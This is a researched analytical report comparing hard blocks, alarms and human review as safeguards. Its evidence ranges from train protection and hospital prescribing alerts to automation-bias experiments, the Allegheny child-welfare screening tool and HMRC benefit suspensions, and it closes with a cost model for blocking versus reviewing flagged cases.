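The most recent estimate, in *Train Protection Strategy* (2025) by the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), puts the reduction at 60% of the risk from passing red signals, speeding and hitting buffer stops. The document gives neither a baseline year nor a method. British Rail's researchers originally predicted that TPWS would prevent about 70% of the risk that full automatic train protection could. The two percentages cannot be compared directly because they are shares of different totals.

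The effect of TPWS is also difficult to separate from that of other changes in the same years. The industry ran a campaign against passing red signals, which would have reduced dangerous errors. Train companies also withdrew their Mark 1 carriages, an old design that protected passengers poorly in a collision, and the newer carriages would have reduced deaths per accident. The Strategy Group credits TPWS and both of these changes with the fall in risk during the 2000s. Comparing fitted with unfitted signals would not isolate the effect of TPWS either, because the industry chose to fit it at the most dangerous signals.

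The number of trains passing red signals is a poor measure of how well TPWS works, because TPWS mostly acts after the driver's error. There were 291 such events in 2014, and RSSB counted 288 in the 2023/24 financial year. The rate had fallen by 25% in the ten years to 2014, from 1.10 to 0.82 per million train miles, so there is no obvious sign that drivers became careless because they expected TPWS to stop the train. But the annual number had risen since a low of 238 in 2012, and these totals cannot show why.

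The 929 automatic stops are better evidence that the TPWS block added protection. In each case, a train had passed a red signal and the driver had done nothing to stop it. Where AWS was working, it would normally have sounded the horn before the signal, so in many of these cases the alarm had already failed to make the driver stop when TPWS acted. In 888 of the 929 cases, the driver did not reset and continue after the automatic stop.

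Most of the 888 trains would probably not have crashed without TPWS, because a collision also requires another train in the wrong place. The figure also excludes the great majority of red signals, where drivers stopped correctly, so it does not measure the reliability of AWS. It does show that the AWS alarm failed to prevent hundreds of errors that TPWS then caught by stopping the train.

### A randomised trial in Philadelphia

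The best-controlled hospital comparison involved warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect enough to cause serious bleeding. In August 2006, investigators at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. In one group, clinicians who ordered both drugs met what the investigators called a "nearly hard stop". The other group worked under the hospitals' standard practice.

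The investigators counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug that had triggered the alert within ten minutes. Clinicians responded as desired in 111 of 194 cases (57.2%) with the near-hard stop and in 20 of 148 cases (13.5%) without it. After adjustment, the odds of reordering the drug with the stop were 0.12 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33), and even the upper limit of that interval is a large effect.

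Random assignment makes it unlikely that the clinicians who got the stop were more careful to begin with. The trial included 1,981 clinicians, but few of them ordered the two drugs together, so the evidence comes from 342 cases. The comparison group followed standard practice, so the trial does not isolate the difference between a block and a dismissible alert with the same wording.

Because the stop was only nearly absolute, clinicians could still reorder the drug, and in 83 of the 194 cases with the stop (43%), they did so within ten minutes. An absolute block would have prevented all of these reorders, but it would also have stopped the clinicians who had a good reason to continue.

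Some prescribers had a good reason to combine the drugs. The investigators ended the trial early, in February 2007, after finding that the stop had delayed treatment for four patients. Two needed the antibiotic immediately and two needed warfarin. In such cases, immediate treatment mattered more than the usual advice against combining the drugs.

### Other hospital comparisons

Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, reviewed 32 studies of hard stops, which they define as alerts a doctor cannot release alone. Four of the studies compared hard stops directly with soft stops, and hard stops did better in three. This agrees with the Philadelphia result, but the count does not show how large the advantage was, and four studies are too few to cover the many uses of such alerts.

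Procop and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing duplicate testing*, compared a hard stop with a soft stop for unnecessary repeat laboratory tests. The hard stop required a clinician who still wanted the test to telephone the laboratory and justify it. The soft stop let the clinician dismiss the alert without giving a reason. The hard stop prevented 92.3% of the duplicate tests, and the soft stop prevented 42.6%.

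This is a favourable case for blocking. A duplicate test mainly wastes money and blood, and a clinician who needs one can get it with a phone call. If the software blocks an urgent drug, the same call could take longer than the patient can safely wait.

Doctors may also accept hard stops more readily when they rarely meet one. According to the trade publication TechTarget, the researchers in one of the reviewed studies thought that doctors had accepted the stops because there were few of them. If so, a hospital that had success with one hard stop might not get the same result from each if it added them to hundreds of other rules.

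### Three levels of control in Shanghai

The Shanghai hospital used three levels of control at once and had far more cases than the Philadelphia trial. Tang and colleagues count a flagged prescription as successfully intercepted if the hospital never issued it.

| Level | Flagged prescriptions | Intercepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 0.99% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
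| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.91% |

The differences are large, but the hospital did not assign the levels at random. It mostly gave warnings for wrong doses and quantities, which a doctor can correct by changing a number. It had downgraded flags about unsuitable diagnoses to reminders, treating them as low-risk. A doctor may be readier to correct a dose than to abandon a drug chosen for a particular patient, whatever the software requires. Tang and colleagues' statistical model adjusts for the patient's age, the department, the type of error and other factors, but it leaves out the level of control, so it can't separate the effect of the level from the effect of the type of error.

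The nasal spray for children shows how much one kind of error can affect the results. The hospital's ordering software filled in a default dose of two sprays, meaning two per nostril, the correct dose for an adult. The checking software treated this as the total for both nostrils, which is correct for a child aged 3 to 11. Children could therefore get twice the recommended dose without the software flagging it.

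After pharmacists corrected the rule in April 2024, doctors had to deal with the wrong default themselves and usually agreed to change it. Over the year, the software flagged 17,729 wrong doses of the spray, and the hospital did not issue 15,113 (85%) of those prescriptions. If all of these flags were warnings, as most flags for wrong doses were, the spray accounts for about two-fifths of warning-level interceptions. Without it, the interception rate for warnings would fall from 54% to about 43%.

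The same change raised the hospital's overall interception rate from 22% in March to 40% in May. The software was flagging many more errors that doctors were willing to correct, though the controls had not become stricter.

The warning level is also a weak version of human review, because a prescription is treated as approved if the online pharmacist doesn't respond within 30 seconds. In 2024, the hospital issued 221 prescriptions this way.

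The timeouts also show a problem with using interception to measure a control. The hospital never issued 74 (25%) of the 295 prescriptions that timed out, compared with 16% of those the pharmacist responded to. Since the pharmacist didn't respond to those 74, something else must have stopped them. Perhaps the doctor had second thoughts or entered a new prescription for another reason. Some interceptions at every level may have similar causes, and would have happened without a warning or a block.

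An interception is also not necessarily good for the patient. Tang and colleagues did not measure side effects, hospital admissions or any other effect on health, and they counted a blocked prescription as a success even if it was correct. The Shanghai data are therefore strong evidence that doctors acted differently at different levels of control, but weak evidence that the strictest level made patients safer.

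### Where the harm from blocks falls

An unnecessary stop on the railway usually delays the train. A stationary train is normally safe, and in the rare case where the driver was in full control, they can explain the situation to the signaller and continue. The more serious harm comes later, when a driver who has experienced many unnecessary stops resets the equipment after a necessary one.

A hospital patient may have no comparable safe state. The four patients in Philadelphia were in danger because the stop, working as designed, enforced a rule that did not fit them.

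Alarms can also lead to harm, even when people follow their advice. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites both the Philadelphia delays and a study of an alert that encouraged surgeons to shorten preventive antibiotic courses after heart operations. Surgical infections rose after the alert was introduced. But a doctor who recognises an exception can dismiss an alert at once.

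If clinicians with the Philadelphia stop had reordered the drug as often as the comparison group did, about 26 of the 194 cases would have had the desired response, instead of 111. The stop therefore seems to have prevented about 85 repeat orders and delayed treatment for four patients, or roughly one known delay for every 21 orders prevented. Whether the benefit outweighed the harm depends on how many of the 85 orders would have caused serious bleeding and how much the delays harmed the four patients, which order counts don't measure.

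## How well do reviewers catch an automated system's errors?

Reviewers catch some of an automated system's errors, but in experiments a wrong recommendation usually makes their decisions worse. The best evidence from real work is more encouraging. Call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania often compensated for risk scores that a software fault had set too low, but did less well with scores that were too high.

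### Reviewing a recommendation

Unlike an alarm, a recommendation contains an answer, such as "high risk" or "refuse". The reviewer usually sees that answer before forming a view and can agree with a single click. Disagreeing takes more work and may require a written reason or a supervisor's approval.

Officials in Catalonia, Spain, use a program called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. They see the program's assessment first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). The paper cites a report that officials disagree with the program only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend.

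These figures do not prove the officials are careless. The 3.2% seems to cover all ratings, not just the high ones, and "high risk" may be a fair label for a group in which 18% reoffend if the average is much lower. As with overridden medication alerts, the agreement rate alone cannot show whether people agreed with the right recommendations.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's recommendation, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem the software did not flag. Most of the experiments below test commission, because participants see a recommendation for every case. Omission may matter more in a real screening system. For example, if recruiters never open low-scoring applications, they cannot correct scores that are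 too low.

People can also reject good advice from an automated system, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output.

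*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes a strict measure of automation bias from a review by Goddard and colleagues. The measure is how often wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement, so people have to make a judgement before they see the advice. Some studies only compare people's accuracy when the advice is right with their accuracy when it is wrong, which mixes the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice.

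### How good does a reviewer have to be?

Suppose a program makes yes-or-no recommendations and a share *a* of them are right. A reviewer overturns a share *c* of the wrong recommendations and a share *d* of the right ones. Then:

accuracy after review = a × (1 − d) + (1 − a) × c

Without review the accuracy is *a*, so review improves it only if:

c / d > a / (1 − a)

If the program is right 90% of the time, a reviewer raises accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong. A reviewer who corrects 60 of these and wrongly overturns 5% of the 900 right ones (45) raises accuracy to 91.5%. If the reviewer wrongly overturns 10% (90) instead, accuracy falls to 87%.

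In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview by researchers who study the subject, gives a hypothetical example in which software diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors diagnose 80% correctly. If each diagnosis is a yes-or-no question and the doctors' errors are unrelated to the software's, a doctor who ignored the software would overturn 80% of its wrong diagnoses and 20% of its right ones. The doctor would be four times as likely to overturn a wrong diagnosis as a right one, but would need to be at least nine times as likely to avoid lowering accuracy, because the software makes nine right diagnoses for every wrong one. In the research that In-Mind reviews, people working with AI also rarely do better than the AI alone.

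Review also becomes harder as the program improves. At 99% accuracy, the required ratio is 99. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's finding that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Reviewers may also miss rare errors for the same reason that people miss rare targets in a visual search.

But accuracy weights every error equally. A reviewer who lowers accuracy may still be worth having if the errors they catch, such as wrongly refused benefit claims, do far more harm than the errors they introduce.

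### The effect of wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the results:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
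|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the advice was wrong. The table does not compare wrong advice with no advice, so it overstates the harm of wrong advice if right advice improved the figures in the middle column. An error rate of 30% is also high for a product a hospital would buy.

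*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis task with 223 healthcare professionals. Wrong AI advice made participants significantly less accurate than they had been at baseline. Correct advice helped them greatly, so removing the advice to avoid this harm would also remove that benefit.

Agudo and colleagues tested whether people do better if they commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. They gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence. Participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The supposed AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third.

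| Accurate judgements | Judged before seeing the AI's assessment | Judged after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| In both cases where the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |

The advice pulled people's judgements towards it whether it was right or wrong. (The lower row has low figures partly because a participant had to get two cases right to count.)

Of the 76 people who saw the AI's wrong rating first, 15 accepted it when asked to confirm or change it, and 26 replaced it with the correct rating. The other 35 must have chosen "medium", so the wrong advice made more people unsure than it convinced.

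Judging before seeing the AI's assessment protected participants only temporarily. Of the participants who judged first, 43.2% gave the correct final verdict after seeing the AI's wrong assessment, compared with 34.2% of those who saw the AI's assessment first, and the difference was not statistically significant. An organisation that wants to benefit from independent first judgements may therefore need to keep them on record rather than let reviewers replace them.

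Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 people, who rated guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment gave an average rating of 18, compared with 28 among those who had already seen it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checking AI-suggested data labels were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra work. Requiring reviewers to give a written reason for disagreeing with a system, but not for agreeing, could therefore discourage them from correcting its errors.

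### Teachers and harsh marks

In the experiments described so far, participants had to interpret evidence. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a much easier check. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with five answers, all labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, for which the fair mark was 8, so the proposed mark was too harsh. The others saw only one correct answer, for which the fair mark was 2, so it was too lenient.

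The researchers also randomly attributed the proposed mark to a colleague or an AI grader. Teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

| Proposed mark | Average distance, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
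| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Goulas and colleagues report that when the mark under review was too harsh, the AI label widened the gap between teachers' marks and the fair mark by 22%. That figure is adjusted for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary from one of the researchers' universities, describes the result as a lower likelihood of correction, but the study's main measure was the size of the gap, not how many teachers made a correction.

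The label had a small effect compared with the gap that remained when the mark supposedly came from a colleague. Teachers may have given too much weight to the proposed mark, whatever its source, but some may have thought that the exercise deserved a 7. No group marked the exercise without a proposal, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap the proposal caused.

The finding for lenient marks is imprecise, and its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, a combined analysis found that the effect of the AI label differed significantly between lenient and harsh marks.

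Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions and gave these ratings only after choosing a mark. The label's effect seemed larger among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap those for other teachers.

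An unfairly harsh mark resembles a wrongly refused claim. If the result carries over to screening, reviewers might be least likely to correct wrongful refusals, which are the errors that a block on refusal is meant to prevent.

### Monitors and large errors

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether people improve a statistical model's predictions when they can adjust them. The 292 participants, many of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted American high-school students' percentile ranks in a maths test. They saw nine facts about each high-school student, such as favourite subject and family background, and a prediction from either the model or another person. The researchers chose predictions that were almost identical across the two sources.

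Participants were randomly assigned either to accept the predictions as given (108 people) or to be allowed to adjust them (184 people). Allowing adjustments made the final predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

The participants changed 63% of the predictions, but they were no more likely to change the worst ones. They changed 60% of the least accurate quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of the rest. When they intervened, they moved the worst predictions by an average of 9.6 percentiles and the others by 11.3. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, published by Oxford Law Blogs, the researchers conclude that the participants failed as an emergency brake.

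The blog post also states that participants were less likely to adjust the model's predictions than another person's. The paper found no significant difference in how often they adjusted the two, but their changes to the model's predictions were about 0.9 percentiles smaller.

The result for large errors does not show that people overlook errors they could have seen, because the monitors had the same nine facts as the model. A prediction is far off when a student does much better or worse than those facts would suggest, and nothing on the screen showed which students had done so. The monitors earned more for accurate predictions, so they had a reason to try, but they had little basis for knowing where to intervene. The experiment is good evidence that people without extra information cannot correct a model's largest errors.

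### Do experts do better in their own work?

Some findings of automation bias may reflect the artificial conditions of experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and gave them decisions in which they had no stake. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that matched their own work. Three other studies of experts doing such tasks found some bias, but the evidence for it was much weaker. Expertise does not reliably prevent automation bias, however, since Dratsch's radiologists and the Greek teachers were also doing familiar tasks.

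Training may help. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, which the researchers cautiously attribute to military education and experience with AI. But they did not randomly assign people to the two groups, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, so other differences between the groups could explain the result.

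*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments by comparing the notes of physicians who had its help with the notes of those who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which is some evidence against wholesale copying. But the notes would also look alike if physicians had largely ignored the chatbot, and the comparison does not measure whether they caught its mistakes.

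### The Allegheny hotline

The strongest evidence in favour of human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" each report of possible abuse or neglect for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave these workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a program that estimates the risk to each child.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the program works. It uses the family's records, including those on earlier welfare cases, criminal justice and behavioural health, to estimate the probability that the county will place the child outside the home and the probability that someone will report the child again. It converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child in the case.

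If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the program labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still screen it out, but only with a supervisor's approval, so the label is a hard stop on the decision not to investigate.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zero, so the program had calculated scores from incorrect data. Most of the displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate the correct scores and see what workers had done when the screen showed a different one. Deliberately showing false scores in real child-abuse cases would have been unethical, so the fault provided a rare natural experiment. The analysis covered 11,802 calls, excluding those where workers had no discretion.

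Workers paid attention to the program. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its launch, but after the launch they investigated 71% of the calls that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%.

Workers also made up for many scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. The results supported these choices, as the county accepted more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated in this range for services, compared with 15% of the others they investigated. Workers investigated cases that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

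Workers did less well with scores that were too high. Outside the highest range, an inflated score made little difference to whether they investigated. They screened out 34% of all cases labelled mandatory and 43% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, so they still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled cases. Some of these families may have needed an investigation anyway, because the score was only one of the reasons to investigate.

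In this study, an "error" is a displayed score that differed from the one the program should have displayed, and even the intended score may have been a poor guide to a child's safety. Workers could also have reached the right decision from the call alone, without noticing that the score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the program had displayed the data behind each score. This implies that workers compensated for the fault in many individual cases without recognising that the program was broken.

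Both here and in the Greek experiment, reviewers had difficulty correcting errors that counted against the person being assessed. This may not be true in general. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human mistakes. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations and discount mistakenly harsh ones. Call workers may fear missing an abused child more than making an unnecessary visit, which would make them slower to doubt a high score.

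### Green's critique

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people cannot reliably provide the protection these policies promise, and that the promise makes flawed algorithms seem safe enough to adopt.

Green cites evidence that people agree with algorithms too often and also override them in the wrong ways. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override risk-assessment programs, typically to detain defendants the program would release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. In Allegheny, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers seemed about equally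 willing to follow the program for Black and white children.

Green's argument about legitimacy rests on more than reviewers' error rates. He argues that if officials trust an algorithm so little that they want people to override it often, they should improve it or stop using it. He applies similar reasoning to a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that may only support sentences judges would reach anyway. A score can improve sentences only by influencing them, and the judge's discretion is then a doubtful safeguard against its errors.

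Green also objects that oversight policies shift the blame. Agency leaders choose the algorithm and decide how staff will use it, but the frontline worker who approved a decision becomes responsible when it goes wrong.

There is good evidence that human involvement reassures people. In-Mind reports that in many studies, people were more comfortable with AI when a person took part, and warns that even a symbolic role can create unwarranted trust. Sele and Chugunova found a similar effect among reviewers. Participants chose the model over another person in 66% of cases when they could not adjust its predictions, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. They also felt more confident in the predictions they could adjust, although these were slightly less accurate.

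But Green's claim that people cannot review algorithms effectively is too broad. He gives the Allegheny study half a sentence and contrasts it with one in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. The two results are compatible, because reviewers can be misled by wrong advice in some cases and correct it in others. Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human review works, and to get public approval before using it. He does not propose replacing reviewers with unsupervised algorithms.

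### Information, time and authority

One reply to Green is that review works when reviewers have independent information, enough time and the authority to disagree. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain the Allegheny results similarly. Workers heard the call, could look up the correct records and had time to inspect them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed, and the researchers question whether newer workers would do as well. This explanation is plausible, but the study could not separate the effects of these advantages.

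The best-supported factor is whether reviewers have information that the system lacks. The hotline workers had such information and Sele and Chugunova's monitors did not, although the two studies differed in many other ways. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, an experiment with professional radiologists. They performed better when given information about the patient's context that the AI lacked, but giving them the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average.

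The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own information. If a radiologist and an AI both suspect pneumonia because of the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is not two separate pieces of evidence. In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, each case is best left to either the radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI advice. A person's independent information may therefore be a reason to let them decide alone rather than review a recommendation.

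Reviewers need the authority to change a decision in order to correct it, but authority is not enough. The Greek teachers could enter any mark they liked and had the labelled answers in front of them, yet on average their marks were still well away from the fair one. The Allegheny workers screened out cases labelled mandatory about a third of the time, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

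Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automated advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which it did, while *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that the effect may depend on the task. The difficulty of checking the advice may matter as much as the time available. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. The online pharmacists in Shanghai had 30 seconds for each prescription, so they would have struggled to check much of a patient's history whatever authority they had.

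Explanations and warnings seem to help reviewers less than one might expect. Green cites studies in which explaining an algorithm's advice made people trust the advice more, even when it was wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants given information about the AI's errors later reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of those not given it. But noticing that a system makes errors is easier than identifying and correcting a particular one.

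An agency could measure its own reviewers, much as a chemical plant runs alarm drills, by adding cases with known answers to their queue, some with a wrong recommendation and some with a right one. This would give the agency both of the reviewer's rates in the accuracy formula. It would need both, because reviewers who often disagree with the system could be catching errors or overturning good recommendations.

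## When does blocking cost less than asking a reviewer?

Blocking a flagged case costs less than sending it to a reviewer when reviewers miss many bad cases or when a wrong block does little harm. In the payments example, if we assume some plausible costs, review is cheaper than blocking only while reviewers miss fewer than about 40% of the bad payments. That limit depends heavily on the cost of a wrong block, which usually falls on the customer, patient or claimant rather than the organisation running the system.

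### The missing safe state

Screening often lacks the safe state that a plant has, and it also differs in who bears the loss from an unnecessary stop. A company that shuts down its own reactor bears the loss, so it has a reason to avoid needless shutdowns. When an organisation stops a payment, prescription or benefit claim, the loss falls on somebody else, and the organisation may hardly notice.

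*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reviews how engineers define "fail-safe". It cites the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz's point that a safe state is a condition of the object under control, not of the computer that controls it. A program that freezes a benefit claim may be working perfectly, but the household isn't safe if it can't pay the rent. Where stopping is dangerous, as with an aircraft in flight, engineers design fail-operational systems, which Kopetz defines as still providing a minimal level of service after a failure. A benefits agency could similarly keep paying a flagged claimant while it investigates.

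By contrast, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), suspended Child Benefit payments immediately in 2025 if Home Office travel records suggested that a claimant had been abroad for a long time. It was looking for people who had moved abroad but still claimed the benefit, and it asked those it suspended to prove they lived in the UK. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC opened 23,794 of these enquiries between August and October, and estimates that 38% of the cases were ineligible. Another 59% were either eligible or dropped from the exercise after HMRC checked payroll records, and the rest had no known result.

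Some of the false alarms came from gaps in the travel data. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home across the land border from Ireland appeared never to have returned. An MP quoted in The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* warned that even a short suspension can cause a poor household to miss rent, go into debt or rely on food banks.

By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, equivalent to about 23 pence for each of the roughly 14,000 people whose payments it had wrongly suspended. When the auditors asked about claimants' experience, HMRC pointed to the low level of complaints and compensation. But claimants had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation, so the total is weak evidence of how much harm the suspensions did.

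### A cost model for one flagged case

An organisation can release a flagged case, block it or send it to a reviewer. The cheapest choice depends on six quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the case is bad
- *L*, the loss if a bad case is released
- *B*, the cost of blocking a good case
- *R*, the cost of the review itself
- *m*, the share of bad cases that the reviewer releases
- *f*, the share of good cases that the reviewer blocks

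The expected costs are then:

release = pL

block = (1 − p)B

review = R + pmL + (1 − p)fB

The three terms for review are the reviewer's time, the bad cases they miss and the good cases they wrongly block.

In the earlier payments example, 4.3% of flagged payments were fraudulent, so *p* is 0.043. Suppose a released fraud costs 10,000, a wrong block costs 200, a review costs 10, and reviewers wrongly block 5% of good payments. All these inputs are illustrative.

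| Action | Expected cost per flagged payment |
|---|---|
| Release | 430 |
| Block | 191 |
| Review, if reviewers miss 30% of bad payments | 149 |
| Review, if reviewers miss 50% of bad payments | 235 |

Blocking costs less than half as much as releasing, even though most of the blocked payments are good. A released fraud (L) costs 50 times as much as a wrong block (B), so blocking costs less than releasing whenever the probability of fraud, *p*, is above B / (B + L), or about 2%.

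Review beats blocking only if:

m < [(1 − p)(1 − f)B − R] / (pL)

With these inputs, the limit is 0.40. Reviewers' error rates in the experiments described earlier fell both above and below this limit, so an organisation would have to measure its own reviewers' error rate before choosing between blocking and human review.

The limit is very sensitive to *B*:

| Cost of blocking a good payment | Expected cost of blocking | Review is cheapest while reviewers miss fewer than |
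|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 | 8% |
| 100 | 96 | 19% |
| 200 | 191 | 40% |
| 500 | 479 | 92% |

In the last row, blocking costs more than releasing the payment unchecked, so even a poor reviewer is worth having. At the 92% limit, releasing everything becomes cheaper than asking a reviewer.

### Costs the model leaves out

The model adds up everyone's costs, but the organisation may count only its own. Suppose a wrong block costs the bank 50 in complaints and lost fees and the customer 150. With reviewers who miss 30% of fraud, the bank's own expected cost is 48 for blocking and 141 for review, so it has a strong reason to block. When customers' losses are included, review costs less, at 149 compared with 191 for blocking. If customers also bore most of the fraud losses, the bank would have too little reason to stop a payment at all.

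An organisation may not know how much harm its wrong blocks cause. The National Audit Office found that HMRC's performance measures focused on catching ineligible claims, and HMRC could not tell the auditors how long it took on average to reinstate a payment. Gareth Davies, who heads the office, concluded in *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* that HMRC had not properly balanced detecting fraud and error against managing the effects on claimants.

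Delay is another missing cost, because *R* covers the reviewer's time but not the customer's wait. If the bank holds every flagged payment until a reviewer answers, good customers wait too. With a miss rate of 30%, review loses its advantage over blocking once the wait costs a good customer more than about 45 on average. Releasing the payment during the review avoids this delay, but the money may be gone before the reviewer finds the fraud.

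With a recurring payment, by contrast, only the instalments paid during the review are at risk. HMRC spent £13.3 billion on Child Benefit for 6.9 million families in 2024–25, an average of about £160 a month per family. If 38% of flagged claims are ineligible, continuing to pay for one more month costs about £61 per flagged claim, even if HMRC never recovers the money. Immediate suspension withholds about £95 a month per flagged claim from people who are entitled to it, at least temporarily. These averages exclude hardship, which would strengthen the case for asking first. When HMRC resumed the checks in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments.

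A bank can refund a customer for a late payment, but nobody can undo the harm to a patient who gets an urgent antibiotic too late. Adding both losses to the same total implies that enough small savings can justify a death. Chemical companies set a maximum tolerable frequency for accidents instead of pricing each one. A hospital could likewise limit how often its software delays urgent drugs, whatever the average saving.

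A bank that considers only the average cost of a wrong block can also miss the best policy. A wrong block might cost 20 for 95% of good payments and 3,620 for the other 5%, such as a deposit due that day on a house, so the average is still 200. If the bank can tell which payments are urgent, and fraud is equally common among urgent and ordinary payments, it should block the ordinary ones and review the urgent ones. With reviewers who miss 30% of fraud, this would cost about 34 per flagged payment, compared with 149 for reviewing them all.

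### The reject option

Machine learning researchers have studied a similar choice since at least 1970, according to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021). A program with a reject option can decline to make a prediction that is likely to be wrong. The case then usually goes to a person.

C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for a simple version of the problem, in which every wrong decision costs 1 and every rejection costs *c*, a number below 0.5. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for a yes-or-no decision: predict "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 1 − *c*, predict "no" if it is below *c*, and reject the case in between. If *c* is 0.2, the program decides alone when the probability is below 20% or above 80%.

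The cost model gives the same rule if both kinds of error cost 1 and a perfect reviewer costs *c*. Releasing a case then costs *p*, blocking it costs 1 − *p* and reviewing it costs *c*, so review costs least when *c* is below both *p* and 1 − *p*.

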